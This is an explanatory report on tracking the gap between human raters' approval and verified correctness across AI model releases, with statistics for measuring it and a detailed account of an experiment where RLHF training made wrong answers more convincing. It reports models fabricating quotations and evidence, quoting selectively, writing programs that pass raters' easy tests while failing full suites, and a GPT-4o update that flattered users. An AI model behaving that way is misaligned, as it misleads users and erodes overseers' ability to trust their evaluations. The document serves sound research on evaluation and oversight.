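# Tracking the gap between human approval and verified correctness across AI model releases

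## Approval, correctness and why they can come apart

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, depend on people to judge the models' answers. These raters may be paid workers, volunteers or experts. The approval rate is the share of answers that raters judge correct. Verified correctness is the share that pass a check independent of the raters, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. The approval–correctness gap is the approval rate minus verified correctness, measured on the same answers. If the gap widens from one model release to the next, the newer model may have improved more at convincing raters than at answering correctly.

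*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A rater with Python experience had up to ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a given problem. The program passed all four tests the rater wrote, and the rater reported complete confidence that it was correct. However, the program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the problem's full suite. An earlier version of the same model had written a program for the same problem that failed the first test a rater wrote and every test in the full suite.

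Both programs fail the full test suite, though the second is less wrong. A developer who saw only the raters' verdicts would record a change from failure to success, and after enough such cases would conclude that the new version is better at programming.

The case is hand-picked, so it shows that such errors happen, but not how often. Their frequency is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up probably inflated the experiment's results, but they accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

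### How ratings enter training and evaluation

For many tasks, people can often recognize a good answer even though nobody can write a formula for one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those judgments into a training signal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in three steps, using summaries of Reddit posts.

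1. Raters read a post and two summaries of it, and pick the better one.
2. The developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts those choices. It gives each answer a single number, r. The standard assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.
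3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores are unreliable on answers unlike those it saw in training.

The second step is there to save raters' time. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, and their training data took raters thousands of hours. Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so the reward model supplies them.

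Developers use ratings again when they evaluate the trained model. In the summarization work, raters preferred the summaries of a small RLHF-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size without that training. These figures measure preference rather than approval. A rater can prefer one of two answers without judging it correct, and both may be wrong.

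An error that raters commonly make can therefore enter the training signal and go undetected in evaluation, because the people who do both jobs share the same weakness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training reward. Before launch, the company tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it, and the company's other evaluations generally looked good, although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the positive user signals and began rolling it back three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Flattery is a different fault from a wrong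 answer to a checkable question, but the launch decision had the same weakness, because OpenAI took users' approval as evidence of quality.

### Correctness, human judgment and the training reward

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that people often run together under the word "reward":

- True correctness is what the developer actually wants. Establishing it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive at scale.
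- Human judgment is what developers collect in practice, typically from single raters working against the clock. These raters take shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and they tend to approve answers that are assertive or long.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic imitation of human judgment. Usually it is a reward model's score.

Verified correctness measures true correctness, and the approval rate measures human judgment. RLHF directly optimizes only the training reward, not either of these measures.

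For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how raters worked. Because the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the suite. This crude reward predicted the raters' verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.49), and nearly as well as one rater's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

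Agreement among people does not guarantee that their judgments are correct. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters thought the summaries were good but researchers thought they were fairly poor. They responded with detailed instructions, training and constant feedback, after which raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time). This improved the data, but researchers can share the raters' blind spots. Most major RLHF papers give no statistics on agreement between raters in their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

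### Why raising the training reward can raise approval alone

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how optimizing against a reward r changes a model's answers in an idealized case. Optimization reweights the answers that the model could already give, so that each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(s·r), where s is the strength of the optimization. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(s·r) among the model's original answers, whether or not the developer wants that trait. If the trait is the same in all of those answers, optimization of any strength leaves it unchanged.

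When a model cannot solve a problem, optimizing for approval can raise its approval rate without making any answer correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, but half come with a tidy, confident explanation. The reward model scores tidy answers 1 and the rest 0. Optimizing at strength s = 2 multiplies the weight of each tidy answer by e², about 7.4, which raises the share of tidy answers from 50% to 88%. If raters approve 60% of tidy wrong answers and 20% of untidy ones, the approval rate rises from 40% to 55%, while verified correctness stays at zero. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and even if the reward model predicts the raters quite accurately.

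The same process also raises correctness when the model sometimes gets the answer right and raters can tell. Shapira and colleagues found both effects in their tests on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions and had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made agreement with the mistake more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest. These results support the mechanism, but the theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, and the tests used reward models' scores without new human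 ratings, so they don't show how far approval exceeds correctness with actual raters.

### Overoptimization and the "gold" score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how hard one can optimize against an imperfect reward model before the results get worse. It treated this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

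Answering the question with human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a synthetic setup. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its scores were defined as the true, or "gold", scores. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

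The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two short formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started, and α and β are fitted constants:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

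In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/2β, and optimizing further makes the answers worse. The researchers fitted the formula on samples of up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions beyond that range, at n = 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave higher gold scores. A larger language model started with a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

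They explain this partly by noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus random error, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing answers whose errors happened to raise the score. Under their stated assumptions, this slows the rise in the gold score but cannot reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that held throughout its data, and keep giving them higher scores well past the point where length helps.

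The gold score was another model's output, so the experiment did not measure people. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation, because it leaves out cases where human labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Later work mostly still uses a model in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold. They found that where rating data is the bottleneck, the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that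 rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by about 40%.

Stiennon and colleagues had seen the rise and fall with human raters two years before Gao's paper. As they optimized harder against an early reward model, raters first liked the summaries better and then worse, until the model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences. The raters caught this problem because the training reward had diverged from their own judgment. When human judgment diverges from correctness, the answers still look fine to raters, so they don't notice the problem. Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human too, so their spot checks may not help much.

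### Why a series, and why checkable tasks

Suppose raters approve 70% of a model's answers, but only 60% of all its answers are correct. The 10-point gap could come from training that favoured persuasive answers, from generous raters, or from questions on which people are easily fooled whoever writes the answer. A single measurement cannot distinguish these causes. If approval rises to 80% and correctness to 62% at the next release, with the same questions and the same kind of raters, the gap has grown by 8 points, and rater generosity does not explain the growth if it has not changed. This is why it helps to measure in repeated waves, or rounds of rating, usually one at each new release. The comparison works only to the extent that the questions and raters stay comparable.

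Measuring the gap repeatedly also makes sense because developers retrain their reward models repeatedly. They collect fresh human comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model on them, which Gao and colleagues recommend as a remedy for overoptimization. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that has drifted away from the raters' judgments, but not the raters' own mistakes, which each round records again on newer and perhaps more polished answers. The gap might therefore grow over successive releases unless the models' real improvement offsets this effect, but only a series of measurements across releases could test that conjecture.

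Measuring the gap between approval and correctness requires knowing which answers are right. For open-ended requests, such as career advice, the only check is usually more human judgment, so the comparison is between one group of raters and another. Wen and colleagues chose two kinds of task where they could compute correctness automatically, so the check could be thorough even if the raters were hurried. The first was multiple-choice questions about long passages, with reference answers settled by readers who had no time limit. The second was programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

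When a task can be checked automatically, developers can train a model on the results of the check instead of human ratings. Training may therefore reward pleasing raters least on the tasks where the gap between approval and correctness is easiest to measure. A small gap on programming problems would be weak evidence about the gap in medical or legal advice, where developers have less to train on besides people's opinions.

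## Calculating the gap and the error rates beneath it

Raters make two kinds of mistake. The false approval rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct (papers often call it the false positive rate). The false rejection rate, m, is the share of right answers that raters judge wrong. The approval–correctness gap combines the two, since false approvals raise it and false rejections lower it.

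Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters reject 20% of the right answers and approve 30% of the wrong ones. They therefore approve 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so approval is 55%, correctness is 50%, and the gap is 5 percentage points.

### The gap formula

Let c be the share of answers that are right. Approval consists of the right answers that raters accept plus the wrong answers that they accept:

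A = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f

Subtracting c gives the gap:

G = A − c = (1 − c)f − cm = f − c(f + m)

The middle expression, which is the easiest to interpret, is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved minus the share that are right but rejected. The gap can therefore be zero even when raters judge poorly. If half the answers are right and both error rates are 30%, the gap is zero although 30% of the verdicts are mistaken. The formula also assumes that the answer key is correct, and an error in the key can make a sound verdict count as a mistake.

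*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for evaluations rated by a language model. It shows that approval overstates correctness when c is below f/(f + m) and understates it when c is above that threshold. For a judge with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A model that is right 60% of the time would get 66% approval, while one that is right 90% of the time would get 84%.

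If f and m stay constant, each extra point of correctness lowers the gap by f + m points, because there are fewer wrong answers to approve by mistake and more right answers to reject by mistake. With the same judge, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 when a model improves from 50% to 60% correct. If the gap widens while correctness rises, and the change is too big to be sampling noise, at least one of the error rates must have changed.

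This inference fails when correctness falls. Suppose the developer switches to harder questions and the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. The gap grows from 2 points to 10 even if f stays at 0.3 and m at 0.1. A change in f also does not have to come from the raters, because f is an average over the model's wrong answers, and the mix of errors can change from one release to the next.

### Why the gap can mislead in both directions

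A widening gap can reflect an improvement in how well raters recognize right answers. Suppose correctness rises from 50% to 60%, false approval stays at 30%, and false rejection falls from 30% to 10%. The gap grows from 0 to 6 points, although raters are no easier to fool. They reject fewer right answers, perhaps because the new model explains them more clearly.

One can split any change in the gap into three parts. Write Δ for the change between two releases and a bar for the average of the two:

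ΔG = (1 − c̄)Δf − c̄Δm − (f̄ + m̄)Δc

The equation is exact. In this example, false approval contributes nothing, the fall in false rejection adds 11 points, and the rise in correctness subtracts 5, leaving the 6 points observed.

The gap can also narrow while wrong answers become much harder to catch. The table follows three invented releases.

| Release | Correct (c) | False rejection (m) | False approval (f) | Approval (A) | Gap (G) | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
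|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 55% | 5 points | 27% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% | 45% | 76.5% | 6.5 points | 18% |
| 3 | 90% | 5% | 60% | 91.5% | 1.5 points | 7% |

False approval doubles between the first release and the third, but the gap narrows. The rise in false approval adds 9 points to the gap and the fall in false rejection adds 10.5, but the rise in correctness subtracts 23. A developer who tracked only the gap would conclude that the problem was small and shrinking.

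The last column is (1 − c)f/A. It also improves, from 27% to 7%, because the third model makes so few mistakes that few are approved even with a high false approval rate.

These numbers don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions:

- The gap is the amount by which an approval score overstates accuracy, which matters to someone who wants to read one as the other.
- The false approval rate is the chance that a wrong answer gets past a rater. It matters most where a single mistake is costly, or where human review is the main safeguard.
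- The share of approved answers that are wrong is the risk for someone who relies on an answer after a rater has approved it.

Of the three measures, the false approval rate most directly tests whether models are getting better at looking right, because it does not depend on how often the model errs. It should still appear next to the false rejection rate, since on its own, a rise in f could mean only that raters have started approving everything more readily.

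You can sometimes calculate this breakdown from published figures even when a paper doesn't print it. The raters' overall error rate, e, is the sum of the two kinds of mistake, (1 − c)f + cm, and the gap, G, is the first minus the second. So approved wrong answers make up (e + G)/2 of all answers, and rejected right answers make up (e − G)/2.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, approval rose by 14.3 points after RLHF and the raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, while correctness barely changed. If we treat correctness as unchanged, more approved wrong answers account for nearly all of the 14.4-point rise in the error rate.

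Their question-answering results look different. With a task-specific reward model, approval rose by only 6 points, but the error rate rose by 15.6. By the same arithmetic, approved wrong answers grew by about 11 points and rejected right answers by about 5. These increases partly offset each other in the gap, so its change looked modest. Chandna and colleagues dispute the cause of these changes, but they didn't rerun the human study.

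### Why old error rates can't correct new approval scores

If f and m are known, one can solve the approval equation for correctness:

c = (A − f)/(1 − f − m)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from error-prone measurements. Lee and colleagues recommend it for automated judges. A developer measures the judge's error rates on a small calibration set with known answers, then uses those rates to correct the judge's results on a much larger set without known answers.

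The same method can fail with human raters if the developer measures f and m once and uses them to correct the approval score of every later release, as the three invented releases show. At the first release, f = 0.3 and m = 0.2. Using those rates to correct the second release's approval of 76.5% gives an estimated correctness of 93%, when the true figure is 70%. Using them for the third gives 123%. The developer would see that 123% is impossible, but could mistake the 93% for excellent progress.

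The correction assumes that raters make mistakes at the same rate on every model, but a widening gap is a reason to doubt this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) lists the same assumption as a condition for reusing one calibration set across models. People sometimes have to rely on it without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. It measured the judge's error rates on a calibration set built around AI-written reviews, then applied those rates to pairs of human reviews too, acknowledging that this step was plausible but untested.

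The correction also magnifies noise when raters can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. A one-point error in approval becomes an error of 1/(1 − f − m) points in the estimate, which is 2 points at the first release and nearly 3 at the third, even if the developer knows f and m perfectly. When f + m = 1, raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, so approval contains no information about correctness.

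So each measurement wave needs its own set of answers with known correctness, which raters judge afresh.

### Discrimination and bias

When false approval rises, raters may have become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or they may be approving more answers overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use when people must tell two kinds of thing apart, separates these possibilities. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

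The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of correctness, which one can picture as a point on a line. Right answers tend to make a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater approves any answer whose impression passes a certain threshold. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the rater's behaviour:

- Discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones.
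- Response bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. Zero means no lean either way, and a negative value means that the rater leans towards approval. Textbooks write it as c, which this account already uses for correctness, so here it is k.

Let z(p) be the point below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. Then:

d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f)

k = −½[z(1 − m) + z(f)]

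At the first hypothetical release, raters approve 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Since z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.3) = −0.52, d′ is 1.37 and k is −0.16. Suppose approval of wrong answers then rises to 45%, which could happen in at least two ways.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | Bias (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Raters say yes more | 90% | 45% | 1.41 | −0.58 |
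| Raters discriminate less well | 67% | 45% | 0.57 | −0.16 |

The last two rows have the same false approval rate but different false rejection rates. If 70% of answers are right, the gap is +6.5 points when raters say yes more and about −10 points when they discriminate less well. Poorer discrimination can therefore produce a negative gap, which a developer might mistake for strictness.

The row in which raters say yes more is the second release in the earlier table. At the third release, d′ is 1.39 and k is −0.95. Across the series, discrimination hardly changes, and false approval doubles almost entirely because raters become more willing to approve.

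A change in bias may come from the answers rather than from raters becoming careless. If training makes all of a new model's answers more polished and confident to the same degree, right and wrong answers both make a stronger impression, and raters who keep the same threshold will approve more of both. The calculation measures the threshold relative to the curves for right and wrong answers, so it cannot distinguish a lower threshold from curves that have both moved up. One way to check is to mix some of the old model's answers into the new wave without telling the raters. If they approve those at the old rates, their standards probably haven't moved.

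*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) lists incentives, instructions and expectations as other things that can shift the threshold. The scoring rule has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence on a five-step scale and counted only 75% or 100% as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. Counting it as approval would have raised f and lowered m without any change in the raters' opinions.

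Zloteanu and Vuorre criticize their field, which tests how well people judge whether a speaker is lying, for relying on the percentage of correct verdicts. That percentage mixes ability with bias and also depends on how many answers are right to begin with. Across the three invented releases, it rises from 75% to almost 90%, although d′ stays flat. At the third release, a rater who approved every answer without reading it would score 90%.

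### How many wrong answers a comparison needs

False approval can be measured only on wrong answers, and better models produce fewer of them. A model that answers 90% of 250 questions correctly leaves only 25 wrong answers. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this calculation for AI evaluations. For f = 0.6 and n = 25, the margin is about ±19 points. At the first release, with f = 0.3 and 125 wrong answers, it would be about ±8 points.

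The gap has a margin of error. Each answer contributes +1 if raters wrongly approve it, −1 if they wrongly reject it and 0 otherwise, so the standard error is √((e − G²)/n). With 250 questions, the three gaps in the invented series would be 5 ± 6 points, 6.5 ± 6 and 1.5 ± 4. The changes between them would be indistinguishable from noise, at least if each release answered a fresh set of questions. The doubling of the false approval rate, f, would be distinguishable because it is a rise of 30 points with a margin of about 21, but changes in f smaller than that margin would not be.

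To plan a study, one starts from the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approval from 30% to 40%, using the conventional 5% significance level. The number of wrong answers needed per release is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 350

This assumes that the judgments are independent and that each is of a different wrong answer. Getting 350 wrong answers takes 700 questions if the model is right half the time, 3,500 if it is right 90% of the time, and 7,000 if it is right 95% of the time.

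Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which the aim is to detect a 3-point difference between two models' average scores. A model that is right 90% of the time would give about 100 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. That is enough to detect a rise in false approval from 30% to about 49%, but not a much smaller rise. An evaluation can therefore be large enough to compare two models' accuracy but much too small to compare how convincing their mistakes are.

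Developers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of judgments by choosing which answers raters see. Where correctness is easy to check automatically, they can run the model on 1,250 questions and send raters all 125 wrong answers along with 125 right ones. Raters still make 250 judgments, but the margin on f = 0.6 falls from ±19 points to about ±9. Developers can then calculate approval for the full set from the formula, using the true value of c. But raters may notice that half the answers are wrong and become stricter, so f and m might differ from their values in ordinary use. Keeping the same mix in every wave at least makes the waves comparable.

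Wen and colleagues used a similar method. They chose 200 questions that the models before and after RLHF either both got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers. They added 50 that only one model got right, then reweighted the results to represent the whole set. They calculated false approval only on questions that both models got wrong, so that neither model had the easier set. Balanced sampling implies roughly 100 such questions. In programming, false approval rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. With 100 independent judgments per model, the margin of error on that 18-point rise would be about ±13 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is quite uncertain.

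Comparing many releases also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Ten releases make 45 possible pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about two on average even if nothing had changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this by adjusting the significance tests across every pair, including those the user might have left out. It also calculates the sample size needed to compare two proportions.

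### When judgments are not independent

The calculations so far treat every judgment as independent, but the same rater judges many answers, and several raters may judge the same answer. A lenient rater is lenient on every answer they judge, and a deceptive answer fools several raters. Statisticians call this clustering, and ignoring it makes results look more precise than they are.

Miller measured the effect on standard tests with real model scores. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When he took this into account, the standard error was 3.05 times what the usual formula gave. On another reading test it was only 1.1 times as large, so the effect varies a lot between tests.

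For groups of equal size, a common approximation divides the number of judgments by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k here is the number of judgments in each group and ρ is the share of variation that lies between groups. A rough value for ρ comes from *Something's different*, an experiment on a detection task, in which differences between participants accounted for 19% of the variation in accuracy and differences between items for 17%. Raters of AI answers may differ more or less than that. With these values:

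- If ten raters each judge 35 different wrong answers, the 350 judgments are worth about 47 independent ones.
- If 70 raters each judge five different wrong answers, they are worth about 199.
- If five raters judge each of 70 wrong answers, and no rater judges more than one, they are worth about 208.

Using few raters does less harm when the same people rate every wave. A consistently lenient rater is lenient towards both models, so the leniency cancels out in the comparison, though differences in how raters respond to the new model remain. For the same reason, it helps to ask each model the same questions. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question reduces the noise whenever they tend to score poorly on the same questions, and in one of his examples it cuts the variance by a third.

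Asking the model the same question many times to collect more wrong answers has limited value, because wrong answers to one question are likely to share a misunderstanding. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, collecting four answers per question halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited answers can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, and only new questions can reduce it further.

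A mixed-effects model can handle clustering by rater and by question at the same time, and it estimates d′ and bias directly. Zloteanu and Vuorre explain how to fit one to individual yes-or-no verdicts. Adapted to AI answers, it looks like this:

z(probability of approval) = a + d·x + rater effects + question effect

Here x is +½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one. The slope d is then d′, and the intercept a is the bias with its sign reversed. The rater effects let each person have their own leniency and ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The question effect allows for questions whose answers tend to look right, or wrong, to everyone. The model treats the raters and questions as samples from larger populations, so its margins of error reflect the chance that other raters or questions would have given a different result.

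Comparing releases requires two more terms in the model, one for the release and one for the release multiplied by x. The first measures a change in willingness to approve, and the second a change in discrimination. *The Modified Imitation Game*, an experiment in which judges tried to spot people pretending to have expertise, interprets its model the same way. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* uses this type of model to measure people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from their tendency to answer "true".

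If a rater rejects all eight wrong answers they see, their false approval rate is zero, z(0) is minus infinity, and d′ has no finite value. A common fix, which *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* applies to judgments of truthfulness, is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. In this example, that gives a false approval rate of 0.5/9, or about 6%. Fitting a single mixed model also makes this adjustment unnecessary, because the model estimates each rater's rates partly from those of the other raters.

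Simpler tests account for only some of the clustering. Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models and tested whether the average increase differed from zero. The p-value was 0.003 in both question-answering set-ups and 0.049 in programming, which had only ten raters. This test allows for differences between raters, but it does not account for correlation between the verdicts of raters who judge the same question. It also uses the overall error rate, which combines false approvals with false rejections.

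An example in Zloteanu and Vuorre's tutorial shows how much the full model can widen an interval. They simulated data based on a real lie-detection experiment, with 106 participants who each judged 40 videos, giving 4,240 judgments. The model estimated d′ at almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If all the judgments had been independent, the interval would have been roughly ±0.08. A developer with a fixed budget therefore usually gains more by paying for more raters and more distinct wrong answers than for extra verdicts on the same answers.

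## Experiments on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Researchers can test whether training itself raises the false approval rate by training a model further on a reward based on human judgment and asking the same kind of raters to judge its answers to the same questions before and after. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind.

Wen and colleagues looked for an effect they called "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by instructing a model to deceive people or by designing rewards that were easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would have a similar effect without anyone intending it. They concluded that it does, and the dispute over their work is mostly about whether the training they used was ordinary.

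### Training the models and recruiting the raters

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

They started with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then applied reinforcement learning in two separate runs, each with its own reward model:

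- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users see two models' answers to their prompt and pick the better one.
- The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about reading questions. Those people had no time limit.

The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic challenges. The starting model here was Deepseek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on about 2,100 reference solutions. As described earlier, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

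For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and had raters judge the answers from before and after RLHF. The reading raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The programming raters were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round of ten answers, including some who agreed blindly with the model and some who appeared to be pasting in ChatGPT's opinions. The remaining raters were therefore probably more careful than a typical crowd. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice.

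Raters on the reading task had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read its 3,700 words, so the raters could search it but not read it all, and they had to rely on the model's argument. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

Correct verdicts paid more than incorrect ones. In programming, the payment also depended on the rater's stated confidence:

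| Stated confidence | Pay if correct | Pay if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater who was guessing would earn an average of $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as real probabilities. The payment scheme pushes doubtful raters to commit to a verdict. It does not favour approval over rejection, but a guess is an approval about half the time, so it may have raised false approval for both versions of the model.

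### How often the raters approved wrong answers

Approval rose in all three set-ups, and correctness barely changed.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate | Raters who made more errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
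| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

As noted earlier, the false approval rates cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

The set-up with the task-specific reward model had the largest increase in false approval, 24.1 points, but the smallest increase in approval. Evaluators also rejected more right answers, which partly hid the change. With the general reward model, if correctness stayed constant, approved wrong answers grew by about 8 points as a share of all answers, while rejected right answers fell by about 1 point. Someone who tracked only approval would have wrongly considered the reading result with the general reward model more concerning than the one with the task-specific model.

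The error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since tossing a coin would give 50%. Because roughly half the answers were correct, the false approval and false rejection rates must add up to more than 100%, which made a rater's approval weak evidence that the answer was *wrong*. The margin of error on 250 independent verdicts is about 6 points, and these verdicts were not fully independent, so the raters may have performed at about chance. In either case, their approval was nearly useless as a check.

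Wen and colleagues considered whether a few gullible raters, or less effort on the RLHF-trained model's answers, could explain the result. The decline was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters getting worse, depending on the set-up, though the 90% in programming was only nine people. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for them.

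After training, raters on the reading task more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. Raters on the programming task mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### How the wrong answers changed

The raters explained their verdicts in writing, and Wen and colleagues used these comments to work out what had fooled the raters. Except where noted, they interpreted selected cases rather than counting how often each cause occurred.

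In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer, but afterwards it was more relevant. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The starting model argued loosely that publishers would benefit. The RLHF-trained model supported the same wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of named researchers and sums in the millions and billions of dollars. The rater agreed, citing the statistics.

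The arguments also became more consistent. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which alerted the rater to a problem, while the trained model defended one option throughout. Its reasoning still contained errors about cause and effect, but they were subtler. In other cases it quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which is difficult to catch even for a rater who checks the quotations against the passage.

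In programming, the wrong programs changed in three ways:

- They could pass all three to five of a rater's own tests, as in the example described earlier, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first.
- They became harder to read. Here the researchers did count, and found that wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Raters who could not follow the logic fell back on testing.
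- They contained fewer of the slips that raters look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and a rater saw the mistake at once. The trained model's program avoided that slip but was still wrong.

The reward encouraged the first of these changes almost directly, because a program that passes the two easiest tests in the official suite will probably pass other easy tests. The trained model did not need any representation of the raters to make this change. It is still a clear case of the harm, because the raters' checks and the training reward both missed errors that easy tests don't reveal.

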